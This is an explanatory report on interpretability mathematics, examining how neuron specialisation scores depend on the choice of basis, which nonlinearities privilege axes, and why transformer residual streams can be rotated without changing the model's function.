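# Privileged bases and what neuron-level specialisation scores can show

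## What does a neuron-level specialisation score measure, and why does it depend on the choice of axes?

A specialisation score measures how narrowly one neuron in an artificial neural network responds to a particular feature of the input, such as one class of images, one word, or one frequency in an arithmetic task. Researchers average these scores over a layer and use the averages to compare networks or to follow a single network through training. But each neuron is only one of many axes along which they could measure the layer's activity. If they rotate the axes, the same activity gets different scores.

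### Activations, axes and the parts of a transformer

For every input, each layer of a network produces an activation vector, a list of n numbers that represents a point in n-dimensional space. Each number is the point's coordinate along one axis, and a set of axes is called a basis. The computer stores the network's weights in the native basis, which has one axis per neuron or coordinate, but an analyst can use another basis. Multiplying the vector x by an orthogonal matrix Q (a matrix whose transpose is its inverse) gives the point's coordinates along a turned set of axes. This change of axes is called a rotation. Each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones, but lengths and distances stay the same: ‖Qx − Qy‖ = ‖x − y‖ for any two activation vectors x and y.

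A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the sentiment of a sentence. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats features as directions in activation space. When several features are present, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. The classic example is word embeddings, lists of numbers that stand for words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen". The gender direction in such a space can point anywhere. In the special case where a feature sits on a single neuron, its direction has only one non-zero coordinate.

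Much of the argument concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and builds up one vector per token as a running sum. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this sum the residual stream. Two kinds of layer take turns reading from it and adding to it. Attention layers move information from one token's vector to another's. MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, or feed-forward blocks) work on each token separately, by the formula

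MLP(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂.

Here W₁ maps the residual-stream vector to a longer one, typically four times as long. The nonlinearity σ then acts on each coordinate separately. ReLU, the simplest choice of σ, replaces negative numbers with zero. W₂ maps the result back to the width of the residual stream. The MLP hidden neurons are the coordinates of the long vector just after σ. Some models also multiply this vector, coordinate by coordinate, by a second vector called a gate. In those models, the hidden neurons are the coordinates of the product.

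### What the common scores compute

Let a be the activation of one neuron, which varies from input to input, and let x₁, …, xₙ be the coordinates of the activation vector for one input. For the selectivity index, M is the neuron's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and R is its mean activation over all other classes.

| Score | Formula | Computed for | Runs across |
|---|---|---|---|
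| Class selectivity | (M − R) / (M + R) | one neuron | inputs, grouped by class |
| Kurtosis of a neuron | mean of (a − mean of a)⁴ / (variance of a)² | one neuron | inputs |
| Variance explained | 1 − (variance left over after the fit) / (variance of a) | one neuron | inputs |
| Uncentred kurtosis of a vector | n Σxᵢ⁴ / (Σxᵢ²)² | one input | neurons or coordinates |
| Participation ratio | (Σxᵢ²)² / Σxᵢ⁴ | one input | neurons or coordinates |

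*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) adapted the selectivity index from neuroscience to image classifiers. The index is 0 for a unit whose average activity is the same for every class and 1 for a unit active on only one class. This range depends on activations never being negative, as after a ReLU. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) uses the same index but adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when a unit never fires.

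As Morcos and colleagues point out, the index gives a low score to a unit that has a little information about every class. In their experiments, batch normalisation, a routine rescaling of activations during training, lowered the class selectivity of units in a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, but raised the mutual information between units and classes. Selectivity was also a poor predictor of how much a network's performance fell when the experimenters silenced a unit. The rank correlation between the two was 0.095 in a small digit classifier and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 networks. A high index therefore means that a unit responds narrowly, but not necessarily that it is informative or that the network depends on it.

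Kurtosis measures how heavy-tailed a distribution is, meaning how much of its variation comes from rare extreme values. It is 3 for a Gaussian, and excess kurtosis is kurtosis minus 3. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) computed kurtosis for single neurons across 100 million tokens, using the values just before the nonlinearity. Most neurons had a kurtosis near 3. The exceptions were the few per cent with a close counterpart in other GPT-2 models trained from different random starting points. These had very high kurtosis, with values that were usually negative and occasionally strongly positive, as one would expect of a neuron that fires only when one specific feature is present.

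Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, apply kurtosis in the other direction, treating the coordinates of one token's residual-stream vector as the sample and averaging the result over many tokens. The participation ratio, which is the number of coordinates n divided by the uncentred kurtosis, gives the same information in a form that is easier to interpret. It measures the effective number of coordinates a vector uses, so a vector with k equal nonzero coordinates and zeros elsewhere has a participation ratio of exactly k.

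A neuron's selectivity across inputs and a population's sparseness across neurons are worth keeping apart because they can disagree completely. Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2011) recount that in neuroscience the two have equations of the same form, and that earlier studies tended to treat them as interchangeable. Suppose all the neurons in a layer are silent on 999 inputs and fire equally on the thousandth. Each neuron then has a kurtosis of about 1,000 across inputs, but the one active vector is spread as evenly as possible across neurons. Suppose instead that the same single neuron fires equally strongly on every input and the rest stay silent. Every activation vector then has a participation ratio of 1, but the neuron's activation doesn't distinguish between inputs.

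Variance explained needs a candidate feature to test. For a yes/no feature that is present on a fraction β of tokens, Gurnee and colleagues compute

1 − [(1 − β) · Var(a | absent) + β · Var(a | present)] / Var(a),

which is 1 if the feature fixes the neuron's value completely. For arithmetic networks the candidate is usually a frequency. The standard small task is modular addition: add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by a fixed number p. Networks that learn it tend to represent numbers by sines and cosines of a handful of frequencies. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with p = 113 and approximated each of its 512 MLP hidden neurons by a polynomial of degree two in the waves of a single frequency. For 433 of them this explained more than 85 per cent of the variance. Output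 weights showed the same sorting by frequency, and from the two findings together they inferred a computation "mostly aligned with the neuron basis".

Other groups compute the frequency score differently. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, use the values before the nonlinearity, in a transformer with constant attention and p = 59, and find that the largest frequency explains over 96 per cent of the variance for most of the 512 neurons. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also works before the nonlinearity and reports the R² of a fitted sine. Measuring after the nonlinearity can change the score, because a ReLU adds overtones to a pure cosine. A single sine wave that fits the cosine perfectly before the ReLU explains only 84 per cent of the variance after it. Adding the square of the wave to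 the fit raises this to 99 per cent. A ten-point gap between two papers' scores may therefore reflect only a difference in formula.

*Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) scores neurons by their weights instead of their activations. It takes the Fourier transform of the weights attached to one neuron and computes the inverse participation ratio, which is the sum of the fourth powers of the coefficients divided by the square of the sum of their squares. A neuron with only one frequency still has two Fourier components, a sine and a cosine. If they are equally strong, the score is ¼ + ¼ = ½, so a score of ½ rather than 1 indicates a single-frequency neuron here. The networks averaged 0.43 when they had grokked (generalised long after they fitted their training data) and 0.53 when they had learned steadily.

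### The same activity along other axes

A one-hot vector has a 1 in one coordinate and zeros in all the others. If it has 768 coordinates, the width of the residual stream in the smallest GPT-2 model, its participation ratio is 1 and its uncentred kurtosis is 768.

A random rotation keeps the vector's length at 1 but points it in a random direction. The standard method for generating a random direction, which Elhage and colleagues use in their argument for kurtosis, is to draw every coordinate from a Gaussian and then rescale the vector. The rotated coordinates should therefore look like a Gaussian sample, with a kurtosis close to 3. For a random unit vector in n dimensions, the expected fourth power of one coordinate is 3/(n(n + 2)). Summing over n coordinates gives 3/(n + 2), and multiplying by n gives an expected kurtosis of 3n/(n + 2), or 2.99 for n = 768. The participation ratio rises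 from 1 to about (n + 2)/3, which is 257. Elhage and colleagues found the same effect in real activations when they applied a fixed random rotation to the residual stream of a 200-million-parameter transformer and measured a kurtosis of almost exactly 3.

Scores computed across inputs also depend on the choice of axes. Suppose there are 768 inputs and each switches on a different coordinate. Every neuron is then a perfect detector of one input, and the feature "this is input 5" explains all the variance of neuron 5. After a random rotation, that feature explains between one and two per cent of the variance of the coordinate that matches it best. Any two activation vectors are still √2 apart, and one linear combination of the new coordinates still detects input 5 without error. The selectivity index is no longer well defined, because rotated coordinates take negative values and its denominator,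 M + R, can be zero.

A less extreme case is a modular-addition layer with five frequencies of equal strength and evenly spread phases. Before the nonlinearity, every neuron in this layer is a pure wave, so a single frequency explains 100 per cent of its variance. After a random rotation, the strongest frequency in a coordinate explains about 46 per cent on average, so a neuron in such a layer that scores 46 per cent is no more specialised than a random direction.

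Leavitt and Morcos trained image classifiers with a penalty on class selectivity. A network could have satisfied the penalty by moving selectivity into combinations of units, "rotating it off of unit-aligned axes". They could not rule this out from the units' scores alone, so they searched each layer for the linear projection with the highest selectivity. This projection was consistently more selective than the units, as expected of an upper bound. Its selectivity also fell as the penalty grew, which suggests that the penalty did remove selectivity.

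Whether the unrotated score is the right one depends on what the rest of the network does with the vector. In the simplest model of Elhage and colleagues, a network compresses an input x into a hidden vector Wx and reconstructs it as ReLU(WᵀWx + b). If we rotate the hidden vector by replacing W with QW, the output stays the same for every input because (QW)ᵀ(QW) = WᵀW. The hidden coordinates get different scores even though the function is unchanged, so the scores cannot be measuring a property of the function. This equivalence fails if the network applies a ReLU to the hidden vector, because rotating the vector and then setting its negative values to zero is not the same as doing these steps in the opposite order. For every score in the table, we therefore need to know what must be true of the axes for the score to describe the network rather than the coordinates.

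### Privileged, aligned, single-meaning

The usual answer relies on the idea of a privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues introduced the term in 2021 for cases in which some aspect of the architecture, such as a ReLU, encourages features to align with the axes. Their list for transformers includes the tokens, attention patterns and MLP activations. It excludes the residual stream, and they add that looking at its "neurons" does not really make sense. The toy-models paper of the following year reserved the word "neuron" for the axes of a privileged basis, but de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, also use it for the residual stream. This report calls the residual stream's axes coordinates.

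Training can single out axes, as architecture can. Adam, the most common training rule for transformers, squares each coordinate of the gradient separately. Singh (2026) notes in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* that this operation does not commute with rotation, whereas the path of plain gradient descent rotates along with its starting point. A privileged basis, in the wider sense needed here, is one that either the architecture or the training process treats differently from a random rotation of it.

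None of this guarantees that features lie along the axes. Their tendency to do so is called basis alignment, and it has to be measured. Elhage and colleagues call a representation basis-aligned if every feature direction has a single non-zero coordinate, and partially basis-aligned if the directions are sparse. Even in a partially aligned representation, a neuron can be polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated features, rather than monosemantic, meaning it responds to only one.

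One of their experiments shows that the three claims are distinct. The network had ten input features and five hidden neurons with a ReLU, so the architecture privileged the neuron basis throughout. Only the sparsity of the features varied. For each level of sparsity, the experimenters trained 1,000 networks and examined the one with the lowest loss. When each feature was present in at least half of the inputs, every neuron was monosemantic. As features became rarer, some neurons began to serve several, and when each feature was present in 5 to 8 per cent of inputs, all five neurons were polysemantic. At 4 per cent and below, each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons. The feature directions were then still sparse, and so partially aligned with the neuron basis, but each neuron served four features on average. A fair objection is that the ReLU isn't useful in this toy network, but the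 same shift occurred in a second network with 100 features and 40 neurons, which was trained to compute absolute values and needed the ReLU to do so. The cause in both is superposition, the packing of more features into a layer than it has dimensions.

Many neurons in the second network had one primary feature with a large weight and some secondary features with smaller weights. Judged by its strongest activations, such a neuron seems to respond only to its primary feature, and the secondary features show up only in weaker activations. Kurtosis depends mostly on the strongest activations because it raises deviations to the fourth power, so it is poor at distinguishing these neurons from monosemantic ones.

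Elhage and colleagues argue that a kurtosis above 3 in an activation vector implies that the axes are privileged. A kurtosis of 3 does not rule out a privileged basis, because the features' own activations might happen to be Gaussian.

de Varda and colleagues add a further distinction, between axes that recur in independently trained systems and axes that match an interpretable property such as number agreement. The recurrence of an axis can be checked without any notion of meaning. For both, their test is whether the native axes do better than randomly rotated ones, which is a much weaker demand than one meaning per neuron: a unit can carry more information about a property than a random direction does and still respond to many unrelated things.

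## Which layers fix their own coordinates?

A layer fixes its own coordinates when the network acts on each coordinate separately, usually through an elementwise nonlinearity such as a ReLU. Without one, the axes are arbitrary. In the compression model of Elhage and colleagues, for example, rotating the hidden vector left the output unchanged. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) gives the example of a network with two weight matrices, f(x) = W₂W₁x, where replacing W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ undoes any rotation Q of the hidden vector W₁x.

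### What can pass through a nonlinearity

If there is a nonlinearity σ between the two matrices, a change of axes has to pass through σ before the next layer can undo it. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which changes can do so. They collect all the invertible matrices A for which some other invertible matrix B satisfies

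σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every vector z,

and call this collection the intertwiner group of σ. If A is in the group, then multiplying W₁ and b₁ by A and replacing W₂ with W₂B⁻¹ gives a network with different weights and the same function:

W₂B⁻¹σ(AW₁x + Ab₁) = W₂B⁻¹Bσ(W₁x + b₁) = W₂σ(W₁x + b₁).

For example, in a layer with two ReLU neurons, suppose A swaps the coordinates and doubles one of them, so that (z₁, z₂) becomes (z₂, 2z₁). The ReLU then gives (ReLU(z₂), 2 ReLU(z₁)), because doubling a number doesn't change its sign. Applying A after the ReLU gives the same result, so A is in the group, with B = A.

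Now let A be a rotation by 45 degrees, which turns (z₁, z₂) into ((z₁ − z₂)/√2, (z₁ + z₂)/√2). Take the vectors (−3, 1) and (−3, 2). Without the rotation, the ReLU maps them to (0, 1) and (0, 2), which are still distinct. The rotation turns them into (−4, −2)/√2 and (−5, −1)/√2. All four numbers are negative, so the ReLU maps both vectors to (0, 0), and no later layers, linear or nonlinear, can recover the difference.

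The general proof needs only one derivative. Write aᵢⱼ and bᵢⱼ for the entries of A and B. Differentiating the i-th coordinate of σ(Az) = Bσ(z) with respect to zⱼ gives

aᵢⱼ σ′(aᵢ₁z₁ + … + aᵢₙzₙ) = bᵢⱼ σ′(zⱼ).

Suppose row i of A has two non-zero entries, aᵢⱼ and aᵢₖ. If zₖ varies while everything else stays fixed, the right-hand side doesn't change, but the argument of σ′ on the left takes every real value. So σ′ is constant, and the graph of σ is a straight line. For any other σ, each row of A has exactly one non-zero entry, and since A is invertible, these entries lie in different columns. A can therefore reorder the coordinates and multiply each by a number, but it cannot mix them. Godfrey and colleagues prove this for every non-constant σ that is differentiable except at finitely many points.

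The possible multiplications depend on the curve. The table includes most of the cases from Godfrey and colleagues and adds tanh, GELU and SiLU. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (Bird, 2025) gives the group for tanh. GELU and SiLU, which are smooth relatives of the ReLU, allow no rescaling, because GELU(cz) and SiLU(cz) are multiples of the original curves only when c = 1.

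| Nonlinearity σ | Matrices A in the group | Matching B |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (no nonlinearity) | All invertible matrices | A |
| Sigmoid, GELU, SiLU | Permutations | A |
| ReLU, leaky ReLU | Permutations with positive scaling of each coordinate | A |
| tanh | Permutations with sign flips | A |
| Power xᵈ, d ≥ 2 | Permutations with any non-zero scaling of each coordinate | A with every entry raised to the power d |

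In every row but the first, the only allowed rotations map axes onto axes. Godfrey and colleagues also show that, for a ReLU, the group of allowed matrices determines the axes. Any finite set of directions that all these matrices map onto itself must consist of positive or negative axis directions.

An analyst can still rotate the hidden vector after the nonlinearity without losing information, by computing Qσ(W₁x + b₁) and using W₂Q⁻¹ in the next layer. But some of the rotated coordinates are negative, which a ReLU cannot output, so no network with the same architecture has the rotated coordinates as its neurons. In this sense, the architecture privileges the native basis of an MLP's hidden layer.

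The proof also requires the equation to hold for every z, but a trained network produces only some values of z, and an elementwise nonlinearity fixes axes only where it acts nonlinearly on those values. Suppose two ReLU neurons are positive on every input the network receives. The ReLU then leaves both unchanged, so one could mix them freely, adding a constant to keep them positive and removing it in the next layer.

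Some vectors in attention heads belong in the first row of the table. A head multiplies each token's vector by a matrix W_V to get a value vector, takes a weighted average of the value vectors over tokens, and multiplies the average by a matrix W_O. The averaging treats all coordinates alike, so inserting any invertible matrix after W_V and its inverse before W_O leaves the output unchanged. Scores for single coordinates of value vectors are therefore arbitrary. Queries and keys, the vectors that determine the weights of the average, have a similar freedom because only their dot products matter. Kim (2026) notes in *Same Function, Different Gradients* that this freedom is smaller in models with rotary position embeddings, which encode a token's position by rotating its queries and keys. The residual stream also has no elementwise nonlinearity of its own.

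### Gated MLPs fix the axes but not the signs

Most current language models use a gated MLP. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, studied twelve such models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, OLMo, Yi and Gemma families. All but the two Gemma models use the variant called SwiGLU, which computes

h = SiLU(W_g x) ⊙ (W_u x), y = W_d h,

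where ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Let g and u be the rows of W_g and W_u that belong to one neuron, and let d be its column of W_d. The neuron adds

SiLU(g·x) (u·x) d

to the output. If we multiply u by a non-zero number c and divide d by c, the neuron's activation is c times as large, but its contribution to the output is the same for every input. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, points out that c can be negative. The sign passes through because u acts on the linear branch, outside the SiLU. In a plain MLP with a ReLU, GELU or SiLU, a sign flip would have to pass through the nonlinearity itself, and none of these curves satisfies σ(−z) = −σ(z).

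The gate row g has no such freedom, since SiLU(cz) is not a multiple of SiLU(z). *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) notes that a SwiGLU layer and a ReLU layer of the same width have equally many scaling freedoms, one per neuron, but that these act on different pairs of weights. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) shows that the hidden neurons of a gated MLP can be reordered, as long as the gate row, linear row and output column move together, but cannot be rotated. The architecture therefore fixes each neuron's axis, but not its scale or sign.

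Anyone who interprets neurons by their strongest activations therefore needs to inspect both the highest and the lowest values. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on French text and −2 on computer code. With c = −½, the values become −3 and 1, and a list of the highest activations now contains code instead of French. Gerstner and Schütze note that strongly negative activations are normal in gated neurons and occur when the gate is open and u·x is far below zero.

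Their own classification of neurons accounts for the sign freedom. It uses the cosine similarity between the weights a neuron reads with and the weights it writes with. A negative c flips the signs of both u and d, and a positive c flips neither, so the cosine between them keeps its sign and that sign is meaningful. The cosine between g and d changes sign when c is negative, so they use only its absolute value. In all twelve models, they found that the median cosine between u and d was positive in early layers and negative in late ones, a pattern that the choice of c could not have produced or hidden.

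A neuron's scale can be changed without changing the function, but it affects training. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) rescaled the linear and output weights of SwiGLU models, leaving the function unchanged, before training them. In a 48-layer model with 63 million parameters, ordinary training ended with a validation perplexity (a measure of prediction error) almost 35 points worse than training with a method designed to correct for the rescaling. Each setting was run only once. Weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, also favours some scales over others, as Godfrey and colleagues acknowledge for scaling symmetries in general. For one gated neuron, the penalty is proportional to c²‖u‖² + ‖d‖²/c², which is smallest when the two rescaled vectors have equal length. This determines the magnitude of c but not its sign.

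### Which scores are well defined?

Because of these freedoms, a score is well defined for a layer only if it stays the same under every re-parameterisation that leaves the network's function unchanged, except that reordering the neurons may reorder their scores to match. Similarly, *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) states that a measure comparing two networks should be invariant to exactly those transformations under which the two sets of activations count as equivalent.

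Kim shows that using a score that breaks the rule can damage a network. Some methods for shrinking a network rank attention heads by the size of their gradients and remove the lowest-ranked ones. Multiplying a head's query weights by c and dividing its key weights by c leaves all predictions unchanged but rescales the gradients. Kim applied such changes to ELECTRA, a language model trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. In the most extreme case, the rankings before and after the change each removed 22 heads, and four of the 22 differed. One pruned model had an accuracy of 94.84 per cent and the other 50.92 per cent, which is close to guessing. Kim also proves that rescaling alone can produce any ranking of the heads if none of the gradients involved is zero.

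The same test applies to the specialisation scores.

| Score | Reordering neurons | Multiplying one neuron by c > 0 | Flipping one neuron's sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity | Unchanged | Unchanged | Changes |
| Kurtosis of a neuron | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Variance explained | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Inverse participation ratio of a neuron's Fourier weights | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
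| Uncentred kurtosis of a vector | Unchanged | Changes | Unchanged |
| Participation ratio of a vector | Unchanged | Changes | Unchanged |

Kurtosis divides a neuron's fourth central moment by the square of its variance. Multiplying the neuron's activation by c multiplies both by c⁴, so the factor cancels, and the sign of c doesn't matter because the powers are even. The same holds for variance explained, which is a ratio of two variances, and for the Fourier score, which is a ratio of fourth powers of weights. Rescaling a neuron or flipping its sign therefore leaves all three scores unchanged in both plain and gated MLPs.

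Class selectivity works in a ReLU layer, except that the tiny constant Leavitt and Morcos add to the denominator doesn't scale with the neuron. It fails in a gated layer, where mean activations can be negative. Suppose a neuron's mean activations on three equally common classes are 5, 1 and −3. The highest mean is M = 5 and the mean over the other two classes is R = −1, so the selectivity is (M − R)/(M + R) = 6/4 = 1.5, which is outside the index's normal range. If the neuron's sign is flipped, the means become −5, −1 and 3, so M = 3 and R = −3, and the index divides by zero. A convention such as making the strongest activation positive could fix the sign, but the negative values would remain.

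The scores computed across neurons fail for a different reason. The vector (1, 1, 1, 1) has a participation ratio of 4. Multiplying the first neuron by 10 and dividing its output weights by 10 changes the vector to (10, 1, 1, 1), which has a participation ratio of 103²/10,003 = 1.06. The network still computes the same function, but the score now indicates almost complete concentration in one neuron instead of an even spread across four. ReLU and gated layers allow this rescaling, but plain GELU layers, such as those in GPT-2, do not, so the participation ratio is well defined there.

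Kim points out that some tools for storing models at lower numerical precision routinely rescale pairs of weight matrices in this way, so a downloaded model may already have been rescaled. Dividing each neuron's activations by their typical size over the whole dataset before computing the participation ratio corrects for this. Godfrey and colleagues do so when they compare ReLU layers of different networks.

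All six scores can change under a general rotation. This is not a problem for the hidden layer of an MLP, because the architecture does not allow such a rotation there. It rules out all six scores for a linear layer, where general rotations are allowed.

Researchers disagree about which transformations a similarity measure should ignore. According to Klabunde and colleagues, Raghu and colleagues wanted measures to ignore every invertible linear transformation of a layer's output, since a linear layer that follows could undo it. Kornblith and colleagues objected that these transformations affect training, and that with more neurons than inputs, such a measure would treat all full-rank representations as equivalent. Their objection means that a neuron score that changes under these transformations can still carry information about the trained weights, such as traces of how training started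 or which optimiser was used. But such a score cannot support a claim about the function the network has learned.

### What happens when a trained layer is rotated

The algebra shows that no single matrix can undo a rotation for all possible inputs, but a real network might still partly compensate, since it has several later layers and only needs to handle realistic inputs. Godfrey and colleagues tested this on a five-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, with an accuracy of about 87 per cent. They multiplied the weights and biases of one layer by a matrix A, froze the network up to and including that layer, and trained the remaining layers for another 50 epochs (passes through the training data). A was either a random permutation with random positive scalings, which can be undone after the ReLU, or a random rotation. Over ten repetitions, the permuted and rescaled networks recovered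 much more of their accuracy than the rotated ones.

Brown and colleagues ran a harsher version on a similar network that had reached 92 per cent. They rotated the first layer's values just before the nonlinearity, froze that layer and retrained everything after it. They then did the same to the second layer, keeping the first frozen, and continued through the network. Retraining could not undo the rotations. The error grew with each further layer and was about as high as in a network whose frozen layers had random, untrained weights. Rotating and freezing only one layer at a time also raised the error considerably, again more in later layers.

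The comparison with random weights is informative because a rotation just before the nonlinearity preserves all lengths and distances between activations, and a linear readout placed there would work as well as before. The damage comes from the ReLU zeroing negative values along the wrong axes. Much of what training had achieved in these layers must therefore have depended on how the activations were placed relative to the axes. This does not show that each neuron has its own meaning, although a separate test by Godfrey and colleagues found fewer human-recognisable concepts in rotated directions than in the neurons of a ReLU layer.

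Fixed axes also don't imply that every network puts the same features on them. Brown and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different random starting points and looked for the reordering of neurons that made the two most alike. The correlation between matched neurons stayed almost constant as they made the networks up to 32 times wider. Two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones at all but the narrowest widths. Godfrey and colleagues connected the early layers of one trained network to the later layers of another. The combined network was nearly as accurate as the originals when the connection could be any linear map. It lost less than ten percentage points of accuracy at all but one of the layers they tried when the connection could only reorder neurons and scale them by positive amounts. Reorderings and positive scalings therefore account for a good part of the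 difference between independently trained networks, but not all of it.

### Moving the preferred directions

Rotating a finished network shows that it depends on its axes. It leaves open whether the nonlinearity drew the representations to those axes in the first place. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested this by changing the directions along which the nonlinearity acts. An ordinary tanh layer applies tanh to each coordinate. Bird's version applies it along other directions b₁, …, bₙ, which for perpendicular directions of length 1 means

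σ(x) = tanh(x·b₁) b₁ + … + tanh(x·bₙ) bₙ.

Representations should still line up with the neurons here if the cause is unrelated to the nonlinearity, but with the new directions if the nonlinearity is responsible.

The networks were small autoencoders, which compress an image into a short vector and reconstruct the image from it. Bird trained them on handwritten digits and CIFAR images, using gradient descent with momentum and initial weights that favoured no direction. He left out normalisation and other components that might themselves single out axes. In the main experiment, the short vector had 24 coordinates and no nonlinearity came before it, so any clustering must have come from the learned weights rather than from a tanh squeezing the values directly.

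To detect clustering, Bird sweeps a cone through the plane spanned by two of the preferred directions and measures the fraction of activation vectors inside the cone at each angle. If the vectors gather around the preferred directions, this fraction oscillates as the cone turns, peaking at those directions. Before training, the fractions were very low. After training, they showed clear peaks at the directions of the modified tanh. In a smaller network with ten coordinates, the same sweep showed no such oscillation around randomly chosen directions or the ordinary neuron axes.

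In the *Emergence* paper, Bird then removed the preferred directions by using the function tanh(‖x‖) x/‖x‖, which shrinks a vector without changing its direction. This function matches the ordinary tanh along the axes, but rotating its input rotates its output in the same way. Autoencoders with the ordinary tanh tended to form discrete clusters organised around the axes, while those with the modified version kept a more continuous spread. A nonlinear function therefore privileges a basis only if it treats some directions differently from others. Because only the activation function varied, there is good evidence that it caused the difference, but the autoencoders were small, and the size of the effect could be quite different in a large transformer.

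In some of Bird's networks, the representations settled as far as possible from the preferred directions instead of gathering on them. This happened in all the small autoencoders whose nonlinearity had one more preferred direction than there were coordinates, and in some planes of larger networks with the usual number. Bird suggests that capacity may be the reason. With ten neurons there are only 20 positions on the axes, counting both signs, but 2¹⁰ = 1,024 corners where every neuron is equally strong and only the signs differ. A vector at one of these corners has a participation ratio of 10, the highest possible, so a layer can organise its activity around its neurons and still score as completely unspecialised.

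## Why does the residual stream have no preferred coordinates by design?

Unlike the hidden layer of an MLP, the residual stream has no nonlinearity that acts on each coordinate separately. Attention and MLP blocks read from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and they write to it by adding the output of another matrix. We can therefore rotate the whole stream and adjust all of these matrices to compensate, without changing the model's logits, the numbers it converts into next-token probabilities.

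### Rotating the whole stream

Let x be the residual-stream vector of one token, with d coordinates, and leave normalisation aside for the moment. The vector starts as the token's embedding e. Each block then adds an update:

x ← x + W_out f(W_in x).

W_in stands for the matrices that read from the stream, which are the query, key and value matrices in an attention block or the first layer's matrix in an MLP. W_out writes the block's result back to the stream. The function f covers everything in between, including the nonlinearity and attention's mixing of information between tokens. After the last block, the unembedding matrix W_U computes the logits W_U x.

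For any rotation R, we can replace every embedding e with Re, every reading matrix W_in with W_in Rᵀ, every writing matrix W_out with R W_out, and W_U with W_U Rᵀ. We also replace each output bias b with Rb and leave input biases unchanged. The new network then runs as follows.

1. The stream starts at Re instead of e.
2. Suppose the stream is Rx when it reaches a block. The block reads W_in RᵀRx = W_in x, because RᵀR is the identity matrix. So f receives the same numbers as before and returns the same result.
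3. The block writes R W_out f(W_in x), which is R times the old update. The new stream is Rx plus R times the old update, or R times the old sum. It therefore enters the next block as a rotated copy of the original, and step 2 applies again.
4. The unembedding computes W_U RᵀRx = W_U x, the original logits.

For example, if the stream is (3, 4) and one row of a reading matrix is (1, 2), the block reads 3 + 8 = 11. Rotating both by a quarter turn changes the stream to (−4, 3) and the row to (−2, 1), and the block still reads 8 + 3 = 11.

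In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) prove this result for transformers and call it computational invariance. R must be the same throughout the network because skip connections carry the stream from each block to the next (*ConQuR*, 2026), and adding a block's output to the stream only makes sense if both vectors use the same axes. The matrices must also be corrected for the rotation. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) confirms numerically that a rotation with these corrections leaves the function unchanged to within an error of about 10⁻¹⁴, while a rotation without them changes it.

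### What normalisation allows

Most transformers normalise the stream before each block reads it. The simplest common method is RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates:

N(x) = x / √(‖x‖²/d + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A rotation doesn't change ‖x‖, so N(Rx) = R N(x). The reading matrix W_in Rᵀ cancels R just as it did before.

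Without normalisation, any invertible matrix S could replace the rotation R, with S⁻¹ in place of Rᵀ. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) proves both cases to show that an attacker who sees only a model's outputs can never recover its final weight matrix exactly, because other matrices give identical outputs.

Normalisation removes most of this extra freedom because it depends on the vector's length. Suppose S doubles the first coordinate. The vector (3, 4), of length 5, becomes (6, 4), of length 7.2. If we normalise it and then apply S⁻¹, the result points in the right direction but is only 5/7.2 = 0.69 times the correct length. The vector (0, 4) comes out at the correct length. The error varies with the input, so no fixed matrix can correct it. The error factor ‖x‖/‖Sx‖ is the same for every x only if S is a rotation multiplied by a number, and multiplying the whole stream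 by one number doesn't change any of the specialisation scores.

Most versions of RMSNorm also multiply each coordinate by its own learned gain, so the block computes W_in diag(γ) N(x). These gains prevent us from rotating directly, because diag(γ)R and R diag(γ) differ unless all gains are equal. But we can store the product W_in diag(γ) as the new reading matrix, set the gains to 1 and then rotate. The resulting network has the same architecture, except that a model that shares one matrix between embedding and unembedding may now need two separate ones.

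Sweeney's answer appears to conflict with this, because he allows only reorderings and sign flips of the coordinates. He requires the gains to remain separate parameters. In five public models, he found no two coordinates with the same gains in every normalisation layer, so no rotation that mixes coordinates meets this requirement. His restriction matters when copying a list of important coordinates from one model file to another. For claims about the function, the larger group of transformations applies, because folding the gains leaves the function unchanged.

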